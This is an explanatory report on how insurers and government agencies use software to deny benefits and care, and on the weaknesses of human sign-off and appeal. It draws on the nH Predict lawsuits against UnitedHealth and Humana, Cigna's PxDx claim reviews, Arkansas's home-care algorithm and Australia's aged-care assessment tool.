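# Automated denials of benefits and care where human review and appeal are weak

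## How a denial is made, checked and appealed

An automated denial is a refusal, cut or suspension of a benefit or of insurance coverage that software decides or recommends. The software may simply apply fixed rules to the answers on a form, or it may score each claim with a predictive model, a formula that a computer derived from past cases. US agencies began using computers to assist benefit decisions in the 1970s. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes later systems that ended people's food aid and Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) with no caseworker taking part.

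Health insurers also use automation. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), by the US health policy research group KFF, cites a survey by insurance regulators in which 84% of 93 insurers used AI or machine learning. That figure includes lower-stakes uses such as disease management programs, so it doesn't show how many insurers let software deny claims.

*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) lists the reasons agencies give for automating, which include cutting costs, clearing backlogs, catching fraud and making decisions more uniform. No agency could have hired enough staff to handle the workload early in the pandemic. New unemployment claims in US states then ran at eleven to thirty-three times their volume in the preceding months, according to *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025).

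### One claim, from the form to the appeal

Suppose Ana, who is 52 and has multiple sclerosis, can no longer cross a room on foot. Her neurologist asks her insurer to cover a powered wheelchair. This is a request for prior authorization, the approval a patient must have before treatment if the insurer is to pay for it. Insurers also review claims during and after care, using much the same reasoning. Ana, her insurer and its rule are invented, but the deadlines below are the real ones for US private health plans.

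The insurer's system then adds diagnosis codes, earlier claims and the result of a walking test from two years ago, when Ana could walk 60 metres. The insurer's rule bars powered wheelchairs for anyone who can walk 50 metres unaided, so the software recommends a denial. The system has worked as designed, and the rule may even be sensible.

The next step is the sign-off, in which a nurse or doctor working for the insurer checks the case before the denial takes effect. A reviewer who can see the date of the test and has ten minutes will probably phone the neurologist, while one with a one-line summary and a long queue will probably click "deny". The second case is an example of thin review, meaning human review that lacks the time, information, authority or independence to change the result. Even a reviewer with enough time may click "deny" because of automation bias, the tendency to follow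 a machine's recommendation even when available evidence contradicts it.

Ana now gets a notice. Her insurer must send it and explain the decision within 15 days of a request for prior authorization, or within 72 hours if the case is urgent, according to HealthCare.gov's *Internal appeals*, the US government's guide for patients. Ana's letter says that she "does not meet criteria for powered mobility". It doesn't mention the walking test, so she can't tell that the insurer denied her claim because of an old result.

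Ana can ask the insurer to reconsider its denial, which is called an internal appeal. HealthCare.gov's *How to appeal an insurance company decision* describes this as a right to a "full and fair review". She has 180 days to file, and the insurer then has 30 days to decide, since she has not yet received the chair. If the insurer still refuses, she has four months to request an external review by someone independent of it. According to HealthCare.gov's *External Review*, the reviewer has up to 45 days, any fee is at most $25, and the insurer must accept the result. External review is available for denials based on medical judgment, as Ana's is, but not for every dispute about coverage. If the insurer and the reviewer each use their full time, Ana waits 75 days for their decisions, even if she answers every letter the day it arrives. Urgent cases are decided much faster, and an urgent patient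 can pursue both appeals at once.

Public benefits follow a similar process but involve different people. Ho and colleagues describe how, in unemployment insurance, a worker files a claim and the former employer may dispute it. A state adjudicator settles the facts, and either side can then appeal to an administrative law judge. Food aid also requires an interview. Someone who loses a benefit generally has a right to notice, reasons and a hearing before a human officer. Citron worried that officers at these hearings tend to presume the computer is right.

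Suppose Ana wins her appeal. Her neurologist sends a new walking test, the insurer reverses the denial and the chair arrives. But the software still accepts any walking test on file, no matter how old, so the next patient with an out-of-date file will get the same letter. That will change only if someone takes the separate step of asking why Ana's denial was wrong and fixing the system. In *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare*, Osman, Paul and Weil (2025) found this step missing from Medicaid home care, where people can win their appeals but "the algorithm does not change".

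In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that welfare recipients have a right to a hearing before their payments stop. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, says that soon after the ruling, and before the software existed, the Yale scholar Jerry Mashaw argued that fair hearings could not by themselves make decisions accurate. He wanted agencies to run quality assurance as well.

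Sign-off and appeal are both called "human review", but neither can stand in for the other because they cover different cases. A sign-off, where an agency or insurer requires one, covers every denial before it does any harm, while an appeal covers only the people who ask for one, and by then they are already going without. Citron gives examples of both designs. In Florida's benefits system, caseworkers interviewed people to decide whether hardship justified extending their cash aid, and the computer proceeded only after that decision. In some Medicaid payment systems, the software applied the usual limit first. When a provider billed for twelve services and the policy normally covered ten, it paid for ten, and the provider then had to ask whether an exception applied.

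Some refusals get neither kind of review because no denial is ever issued. In 2005, Florida's online benefits application had no menu option for relatives applying on a child's behalf. State law entitled them to apply, but the website was the only way to do so, and caseworkers could not override the menu.

### Rules, matches and predictions

The rule that caused problems for Ana is a fixed rule, meaning that people wrote it and the software applies it the same way every time until people change it. Data matching compares records from different sources, such as the income on a benefit form and the income in a tax file, and treats a mismatch as a reason to act. A predictive model finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Medicare Advantage plans used one such model, nH Predict, to estimate how long patients would need care. The government pays these private insurance plans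 to provide Medicare benefits to older and disabled Americans.

In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also distinguish learned systems that copy people's past judgments from those that predict an outcome in the world. According to KFF, some newer insurance tools learn from an insurer's old claims to predict the coverage decision. Such a model copies past judgments, so it will tend to reproduce old wrongful denials along with the sound ones, and it will look accurate to anyone who scores it against the insurer's own records.

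Some of the best-documented harms came from simple rules rather than predictive models. Citron found that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system between 2004 and 2007, and that the system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. One rule refused Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer based on income limits that were not in any law. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised welfare debts by spreading a year's income evenly across fortnights, needed only data matching and division.

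Simple rules can fail when a programmer mistranslates a policy or guesses at what a vague one means. The form may also have no place to record a fact that matters. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan retell the case of an assessor who recorded that a home-care applicant had no foot problems because the applicant was an amputee. A caseworker applying the same rule on paper might make the same mistake in one case, but software would repeat it in every similar case. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that coded rules belong in the same category as more sophisticated AI because their failures harm more people, are harder to trace to a cause, and are harder for the people affected to contest.

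### Wrongful denials and wrongful approvals

A denial is wrongful if the person had a right to what was denied under the rules in force. A wrongful approval is the approval of a payment or treatment that those rules did not allow. These definitions take the rules as given, so a harsh rule that is correctly applied produces no wrongful denials.

With the same evidence, reducing wrongful approvals increases wrongful denials, because the evidence in a file is never perfect. In an invented example, software reviews 900 valid claims and 100 invalid ones and denies every claim that looks doubtful enough. With a lenient cutoff, it might deny 60 of the invalid claims and 45 of the valid ones. With a strict cutoff, it might deny 90 of the invalid claims and 180 of the valid ones. The strict cutoff prevents 30 more wrongful approvals but adds 135 wrongful denials. Because most claims are valid, even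 a modest error rate among them can account for a large share of all denials (here 43% under the lenient cutoff and 67% under the strict one). Requiring another document from every applicant works much like tightening the cutoff. Better evidence, such as a current walking test in every file, would reduce both errors, but collecting it takes time and money.

How hard an agency works to avoid an error depends partly on whether that error costs it money. SNAP, the US food aid program, measures both incorrect payments and wrongful denials. The payment error rate counts benefits that states paid in the wrong amount, whether too much or too little, and USDA (2026) put it at 10.62% for fiscal year 2025. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger advocacy group, points out that a state could bring this rate to zero by denying everybody. From 2027, states with high payment error rates must pay part of the cost of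 benefits, but they face no comparable charge for denying people who qualify.

USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports errors in 44.5% of denials, terminations and suspensions in fiscal year 2023, including late letters, unclear notices and procedural mistakes. The decision itself was wrong in 17% of cases, which is the closest figure to a rate of wrongful denial. FRAC treats the next year's entire error rate, 43.81%, as wrongful denials, which probably overstates the problem considerably. But FRAC also notes that applicants who could not reach a caseworker for the required interview count as correctly denied, so the 17% leaves out some people who should have received food aid.

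### The charge against fast denials, and the defence

The central claim to be tested is that fast decisions multiply errors, thin review passes them, and weak appeal rights leave them standing. It can be put as a product:

wrongful denials left standing = V × e × (1 − s) × (1 − a × r)

Here V is the number of valid claims, e the share of them that the software marks for denial, and s the share of those mistakes that sign-off catches. Of the wrongful denials that remain, a is the share that people appeal and r the share of those appeals that succeed. Put in some invented numbers. With 100,000 valid claims and an error rate of 5%, the software marks 5,000 valid claims for denial. If sign-off catches a tenth of them, 4,500 go out. If a tenth of those people appeal and 80% of them win, 360 get their benefit and 4,140 do not. An 80% success rate sounds like a system that corrects itself, and here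 it leaves 92% of the wrongful denials in place. (Published figures can't simply go into the formula. The usual appeal rate is the share of all denials that people appeal, and the reversal rate is the share of appealed denials that a reviewer overturns in full or in part. Neither separates the wrongful denials from the rest.)

The first argument for automating these decisions is speed, because delay also harms people. According to Ho and colleagues, about 90% of first unemployment payments arrived within three weeks before the pandemic. That share then fell to nearly 50%, and early in the pandemic roughly one applicant in ten waited more than seventy days. Software can shorten such queues, and much of it is designed to approve people. Insurers have long used decision trees to generate approvals, and schools enrol children for free lunches by matching their names against benefit rolls, without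 requiring an application. Refusing some care is also legitimate. Prior authorization is meant to stop treatment that does the patient little good. That is the stated purpose of WISeR, a pilot that brings AI-assisted prior authorization to traditional Medicare (the US government health insurance for older and disabled people that pays providers directly).

Human decision-makers also have a poor record. Low and Pistaferri (2025), in *Disability Insurance*, found that false rejections were widespread in US disability awards, and that women who could not work were 12.8 percentage points more likely to be rejected than comparable men. Garcia-Gomez (2023), in *Selective exercise of discretion in disability insurance awards*, found that around a quarter of assessors were more lenient than average with applicants from one wage group and stricter than average with another. Federal auditors who sample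 state unemployment decisions require only 75% of them to pass a quality check. From 2010 to 2019, states met that standard 52% of the time. Staff were already working with computers, so these audits don't isolate human error, but they rule out the idea that software spoiled a careful human process.

A fixed rule would at least treat the man and the woman alike if their files were alike. That is a real gain, but it extends only to people assessed under the same rule. Osman and colleagues ran the same person through five states' home-care algorithms, all meant to apply one federal requirement. Each algorithm was consistent with itself, but the results differed significantly from state to state.

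The comparison therefore has to cover each whole route, including its checks and appeals. Suppose caseworkers handling the same 100,000 valid claims wrongly deny 8% of them, supervisors catch 30% of those mistakes, a fifth of the people whose denials remain then appeal, and the same 80% of appeals succeed. That leaves 4,704 wrongful denials, against 4,140 for the software, which also approves claims sooner. If the software's error rate rises from 5% to 6% and nothing else changes, its total becomes 4,968, more than the caseworkers'.

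## How software denies a claim in seconds

A computer needs a fraction of a second to compare Ana's 60-metre walk with a 50-metre limit and recommend a denial. A predictive model can be almost as quick, but it produces an estimate, and somebody still has to decide how to use it. Two lawsuits now concern how estimates from one such model, nH Predict, were used. The model belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital for several Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealth Group, the parent of the largest of those insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020.

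### From an estimate to a cutoff

nH Predict is for patients who leave hospital for a skilled nursing facility, where they get daily nursing or therapy after something like a stroke or a broken hip. Patients who are suing UnitedHealth describe the model in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). It takes a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function and compares them with the records of similar patients in a database of six million. A sample report that Medical Xpress (2023) describes also used a cognition score. The disputed output is the expected length of stay. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists several others, including the intensity of therapy, the risk of a return to hospital, and where similar patients went next.

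*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a patient who entered a skilled nursing facility on June 3, 2019. The model predicted a stay of 16.6 days. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17.

The plaintiffs' explanation would be that staff treated the prediction as a limit. They allege that UnitedHealth set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and disciplined or fired employees who deviated from the model. Healthcare Finance News traces the 1% goal to an investigation by STAT, a health news outlet. On a prediction of 16.6 days, 1% is four hours. (If the goal applied to an employee's average, it would leave more room, since one patient's short stay could offset another's long one.)

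UnitedHealth says its care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, use the model's prediction to help set a date for checking whether the patient still qualifies. The coordinator then either extends coverage or refers the case to a doctor, and only the doctor can deny coverage. On this account, the denial may have come on day 17 because staff reviewed the case that day.

A single denial is consistent with both accounts, but records from a few thousand patients could distinguish them. Many patients would keep their coverage well past the predicted date if doctors judged each case afresh, whereas coverage would tend to end on or just before that date if staff used it as a limit. Scheduling reviews around the predicted date would also cause some clustering, so the most useful figure would be how often reviewers extended coverage past it.

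Even a perfectly accurate estimate makes a bad limit on coverage. Suppose ten patients with the same profile need skilled care for 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 26, 36 and 50 days. The median is 17 days. If the insurer stops paying after day 17, five patients lose coverage while they still need care, and 65 of the 210 days the group needs aren't covered. Better data or a better model wouldn't help, because half of the patients with any profile need longer than the median by definition. If the model predicted the mean instead (21 days here, because a few long stays pull it up), the limit would still cut off three of the ten.

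Training a model on past stays is also a problem, because the records show how long patients stayed rather than how long they needed to. Medicare patients owe a share of the cost after 20 days in a facility, so some probably go home early to save money. A model trained on their records will treat those early departures as recoveries.

### One fault, many denials

Because software repeats a mistake in every similar case, its wrongful denials tend to come in large batches. Suppose 1,000 patients share a profile, and clerks working independently have a 5% chance of wrongly denying each one. They will wrongly deny about 50 patients, and 95% of the time the total will be between about 36 and 64. Now suppose one program handles all 1,000 patients and has a 5% chance of containing a fault that wrongly denies everyone with this profile. The expected number of wrongful denials is still 50, but the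 actual number will be 0 or 1,000. The program's errors are correlated, meaning that if it gets one case wrong, it is more likely to get the others wrong too.

This makes a second opinion less useful. A patient who reapplies after a clerk's mistake will probably reach another clerk who gets it right, but the same program will give the same answer to the same file. Changing insurers may not help either, because Humana has also used naviHealth as a contractor since 2017. Audits can also miss the fault, because a sample of 100 files from the whole caseload may include none from a rare profile in which every decision is wrong.

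One advantage of correlated errors is that a single repair can fix all future cases, which isn't possible when hundreds of clerks make scattered mistakes. Robodebt's income averaging went wrong in the same way for many people with uneven earnings, so there was one method to correct.

People's errors are never fully independent, because colleagues share manuals and trainers. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat critically ill patients over long periods, grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after the company trained its reviewers on how to assess those requests. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations could not establish how far Humana used software to deny care, so the training may have done much of the work. (Humana had also relaxed some requirements during the pandemic, and part of the increase may be a return to normal.)

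### The Senate subcommittee's figures

The subcommittee's majority staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together cover nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members. The staff focused on care after a hospital stay, called post-acute care, where insurers can save a lot of money. In traditional Medicare in 2022, an average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost about $14,650, while 30 days of home health visits cost about $1,907.

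UnitedHealthcare initially denied 10.9% of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022. The rate rose most sharply for skilled nursing facilities, from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022. The subcommittee describes 2022 as naviHealth's first full year of managing those facilities for UnitedHealthcare.

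The timing doesn't prove that nH Predict caused the rise. These figures count refusals to admit patients, while the model's length-of-stay estimate mainly concerns patients already in a facility. But notes in a January 2022 UnitedHealthcare presentation describe a coordinator using nH Predict "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement". UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the notes were wrong if they implied that the model decided admissions. In its 2026 memorandum, UnitedHealth Group says coordinators have not used the model in any part of prior authorization since May 2023, which suggests that some did before then.

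The timing also makes the cause of the increase harder to identify. UnitedHealth says naviHealth began some of this work in July 2019, well before the steepest rise. When naviHealth later took on more of it, UnitedHealthcare got naviHealth's staff and checklists along with its model. Pandemic waivers relaxed some admission rules from March 2020, which may have held down that year's denial rate, but they can't explain the whole increase because the rate was only 8.7% in 2019, before the waivers.

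UnitedHealthcare was also testing a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those it held for staff to review. According to the minutes of an April 2021 meeting, early tests produced quicker reviews and more denials. This is better evidence of cause than the annual rates because it comes from a trial of the tool itself, although the tool is not nH Predict. The minutes attribute the extra denials to evidence that the original reviewers had missed, so some of them may have been correct. Still, the test shows why it isn't enough for an insurer to promise that its software can only approve requests, since software can also raise denials by choosing which requests staff examine more closely.

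CVS, by contrast, began using AI in April 2021 to reduce spending on skilled nursing facilities, yet its denial rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable from 2019 to 2022. Over the same period, the number of post-acute requests it put through prior authorization rose 57.5%, while its enrollment grew by only about 40%. The number of denials can therefore grow even when the denial rate is stable. UnitedHealthcare's figures are a good reason to investigate nH Predict, but they are weak evidence of its effects.

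The subcommittee also found that Humana's denial rate for post-acute care in 2022 was "over 16 times higher" than its denial rate for all requests. Readers often mistake this for a comparison of AI with human reviewers. The equivalent ratio at both UnitedHealthcare and CVS was about three. An insurer that approves nearly all other requests will have a high ratio even if its denial rate for post-acute care is ordinary.

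The documents also show that in December 2022, UnitedHealthcare employees discussed using machine learning to identify post-acute cases that patients were likely to appeal. One of them described the aim as making the correct decision early, and a tool that did this could spare some people months of trouble. But it would direct the insurer's attention to people who were going to appeal anyway, so appeals and reversals would fall while wrongful denials for everyone else could continue.

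In July 2026, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked the same three insurers about denials of care after federal inspectors found that some barriers to post-acute care had worsened, according to LeadingAge's *Senators Query MA Plans on PAC Prior Authorization Denials* (2026).

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fell at home in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth covered his care in a nursing facility from July 1 to July 20, then stopped because it judged more days medically unnecessary. His estate alleges that he had been in physical therapy for only two and a half weeks and that his therapist's notes still recorded weakness and paralysis. His appeals failed, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in July 2023.

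That November, his estate and other patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors and knew the model had a 90% error rate, a figure they base only on denials that were appealed. They also allege that the company refused to give patients and doctors the model's reports, calling them proprietary.

UnitedHealth has rejected this from the start. In 2023 a spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company based its decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of each member's plan. In its 2026 memorandum, the company said that naviHealth employs about 122 doctors to decide these cases, and that they make every denial on medical grounds without relying on nH Predict. If that is true, it answers the charge that no doctor was involved, but it doesn't show how closely the doctors reviewed each case.

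The patients first had to show that they could sue. Medicare law normally requires people to complete a four-level appeals process before going to court, and none of the plaintiffs had. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excused them from this requirement in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). He found that waiting could cause harm that later payment would not repair, since patients had to buy care themselves or go without, and some had got worse or died. He also found that finishing the process would be futile if two allegations were true, as he had to assume at that stage. The first was that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal. Glennette Kell, for example, says she won an appeal on September 27, 2023, a day after receiving the next denial. The second was that UnitedHealth paid the few claims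 that reached the late stages, so nobody ever got the final decision needed to sue.

Humana faces a similar case in Kentucky. In the *Plaintiffs’ First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), JoAnne Barrows and four other patients allege that Humana also used nH Predict in place of doctors. In its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiffs’ Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025), Humana argued against following Tunheim because the plaintiffs' own successful appeals proved that appealing was not futile. This argument is reasonable if an appeal is meant to restore one person's coverage, but weaker if a new denial follows a few days later or if the patients want to stop the insurer from using the model, which no appeal can order.

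Judge Tunheim let only two of the seven claims against UnitedHealth continue. Federal Medicare law overrides state law on how insurers make coverage decisions, which ruled out the claims that would have required him to judge whether the denials were reasonable. The surviving claims are for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract. UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made the decisions, so the court can ask whether the company kept that promise. The patients could therefore win without proving that any denial was medically wrong, and proving that many were would not be enough if clinical staff and doctors really made the decisions.

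That question shaped the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), which set out on March 9 what evidence UnitedHealth must hand over. The company must produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. It must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the care coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations. Those records should help settle whether the 1% target existed and how managers enforced it. But the company may withhold the model's source code, data and rules, along with the medical guidelines behind it. That will make it hard for outside experts to test the model's accuracy, though they wouldn't need the code to compare predicted stays with the dates when coverage ended.

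The patients have since argued, in their *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), that members overpaid for their plans because they did not get the human review they were promised. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which can stop courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins allowed it to add this defence on September 1, 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026).

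Three days later, UnitedHealth Group again denied the allegations about nH Predict in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). The court had not yet decided whether the patients could sue on behalf of a wider class of members. Their request to do so is due on December 31, 2026, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May. The September ruling reopened parts of that schedule. Three of the plaintiffs who were alive when the patients amended their complaint in April 2024 have since died, and their estates are continuing the case.

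## Human sign-off without time or power to disagree

An insurer can truthfully say that a doctor approved every denial even if the doctor spent about a second on each one. In 2023 the news outlet ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, handled some of its claims this way. Sign-off can also fail when reviewers have enough time but no power to disagree. In Arkansas and Australia, nurses and assessors spoke to each person at length but had to accept the care hours or funding the software set.

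### 1.2 seconds per denial

Cigna's system is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". A doctor's bill for a test carries one code for the test and another for the patient's condition. PxDx checks whether that condition is on Cigna's list for that test. Cigna pays automatically if it is, and otherwise the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor the insurer employs to review claims. Medical directors get these claims in batches of up to 50, according to Becker's, in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*.

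Company documents that ProPublica reviewed show that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes a claim, the same work would have taken 50,000 hours, enough to occupy about 145 doctors full time for those two months. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000 claims in the period, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

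At 1.2 seconds a claim, a batch of 50 takes one minute. A former Cigna doctor described a faster pace: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Former employees also told ProPublica that the medical directors didn't see patients' records.

Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, was one of the patients whose claims Dopke denied. His own doctor had ordered a vitamin D test because of stubborn bone pain, and the test found a deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test wasn't medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to prove without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found that it had been justified.

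Speed was central to how PxDx saved money. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who led its development, told ProPublica that small claims used to cost more to review than to pay. A nurse would screen each claim before a medical director examined it, and former executives put the cost of processing a denial at up to a few hundred dollars. So Cigna often paid. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, and a conventional review could easily have cost that much. For claims like these, the alternative to a one-second review was probably to pay without any review, as Cigna had been doing with the nerve test. Requiring ten minutes of a doctor's time would therefore have removed much of the reason to deny them.

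Cigna disputes ProPublica's account in a statement on its website. It says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as vitamin D screening and chemical peels, and that it reviews bills after treatment, so nobody is refused care. Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, and those in Cigna's network shouldn't bill the patient for it. Cigna says it automatically pays 94% of PxDx claims. It also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides of a lawsuit summarised their positions. Cigna said medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information" before approving a denial.

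Some of this is a good defence. An unexpected $350 bill does far less harm than losing a place in a nursing facility, and if the doctor entered the wrong code, resubmitting the claim is quicker than any appeal. But the 94% are claims that the software paid without involving a doctor, so the figure doesn't show how carefully doctors reviewed the rest. If the same percentage applied in early 2022, 300,000 denials would mean that about five million claims went through PxDx in two months.

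A more useful figure would be the share of mismatched claims that medical directors decided to pay, which Cigna's statement doesn't include. Even a share near zero wouldn't prove that the review was superficial, because careful doctors would rarely disagree with a list that was nearly always right. The information the doctors had matters more. By Cigna's account, they worked mainly from the codes and the policy that the software had already compared. They could use these to catch a matching error, but not to recognize that a patient needed the test for a reason missing from the codes.

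### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Patients sued Cigna over PxDx in federal court in California in July 2023. A Cigna medical officer stated that patients receive a separate letter when PxDx leads to a denial, and that there was no such letter for Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, or for two other plaintiffs. The patients had no evidence to the contrary, so Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed those three plaintiffs' claims about PxDx in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He also dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits, because none had pointed to specific plan terms that covered their treatment.

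The surviving claims are about who made the decisions. The patients say Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would judge medical necessity, and California law reserves that judgment for licensed clinicians. Cigna argued that it had complied because doctors signed off on the denials. Drozd rejected this reading of the plans, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At this stage he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, including the 1.2-second figure, so his ruling doesn't establish how Cigna's doctors worked.

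Cigna (2025) has since admitted in its formal answer that it used PxDx to determine whether some services were medically necessary, but it denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The label matters little to these claims, because if the plans promised a doctor's judgment, neither a simple list of codes nor a sophisticated model can replace it.

By August 2026 only two plaintiffs remained, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, both sides proposed giving the patients until October 29, 2026 to ask to represent a wider class of members. Written arguments on the request would run until March 2027. The court had earlier scheduled the trial for November 30, 2027. Cigna faces a similar case in Connecticut, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, and the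 two sets of plaintiffs are sharing Cigna's witnesses.

### Arkansas's home-care algorithm

Arkansas Medicaid pays for aides to help disabled people with tasks such as bathing, dressing and eating, so that they can live at home. Until 2016, a state nurse visited each person, worked through a long questionnaire and used professional judgment to set the weekly hours of help. The state then began using an algorithm to set the hours. Nurses still visited and asked the questions, but the software used about 60 of the answers to sort people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

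Colin Lecher's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018), published by The Verge, describes how an algorithm cut the help given to Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. When people asked the nurses why they had lost hours, the nurses could only tell them that the computer had decided.

Some of the cuts came from programming mistakes. Lecher reports that the state's software vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes problems. The software also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. These mistakes were discovered during a lawsuit.

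If the nurses had kept their discretion, they could have restored a person's hours without knowing anything about the code. They might also have exposed the faults sooner, because if nurses across the state had kept raising the hours of people with cerebral palsy, the agency would have had a reason to check how the software treated that diagnosis.

The courts stopped the state from using the algorithm on procedural grounds, not because the nurses had lost their discretion. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against its use. In May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen of the Pulaski County Circuit Court struck down the rule that had introduced the algorithm because the state had not properly notified the public before adopting the rule. A state that followed the right procedure could still adopt an algorithm that nurses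 had no power to overrule.

### Australia's aged-care tool

Australia set up a similar arrangement in November 2025, when it launched Support at Home, which funds care for older people in their own homes. An assessor visits or calls the person and enters details of their health, mobility and circumstances into the Integrated Assessment Tool. Fixed rules then assign one of eight funding levels, and a separate algorithm rates how urgently the person needs help. The assessor can't change either result.

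Yet the government's May 2025 guide had told assessors that they could accept or adjust the tool's results, according to HelloCare (2025), an Australian aged-care news site. A Senate inquiry later heard that the government had decided to remove this power about a year before it issued the guide, in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, as The Medical Republic reported in *What are human assessors good for*.

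Under Australia's aged-care law, an official called an assessment delegate formally decides each person's funding level. The law requires delegates to follow the method set out in the rules, according to an internal note that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. Delegates would therefore have to approve a level they thought was wrong, even if they had a whole day for each case.

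Aged Care Minister Sam Rae told Parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input", according to HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026). That is accurate, since the funding level depends on the assessor's answers. The department has blamed wrong results on those answers, as The Medical Republic reported in *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. But the result can be too low even when every answer is correct, perhaps because the rules give too little weight to a serious need or because no question asks about it. The assessor then has no mistake to fix and can help only by exaggerating another answer.

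In August 2026, The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* described a new function that lets assessors reopen and amend a finished assessment. This would help someone like Ana, whose denial rested on an out-of-date walking test, but not someone the rules place at the wrong level even though their details are current.

The department's main argument for standardised results is fairness. Aged-care funding is limited, and fixed rules give people with the same answers the same support. If assessors could override the tool, some would probably be more generous than others, as Garcia-Gomez found among disability assessors. This is a good reason to make assessors justify each override and to check for uneven use, but a weaker reason to forbid overrides. Speed is also a weak reason to forbid them. In October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting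 for an aged-care assessment, with an average wait of 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office. They were waiting for an assessor, so spending a few more minutes on an occasional override would add little to the delay.

People can ask for a review of their result. Liao, writing for Aged Care Guide, reports that reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while people withdrew another 215 requests. Reviewers therefore changed or set aside 59% of the decisions they ruled on, but nearly half of all requests were withdrawn. If reviewers must follow the same rules, they can correct a person's answers but not how the tool scores them.

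On October 26, 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, found that the department had run the assessment system unreasonably (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box" because the public could not see how answers produced results. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on October 6, but it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

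The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. It defended the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of its questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25. The Ombudsman replied that the trials involved earlier versions of the tool. The investigation provides strong evidence that assessors lack authority, but it didn't test whether the tool's results were clinically correct, so it doesn't show how many people are getting too little care.

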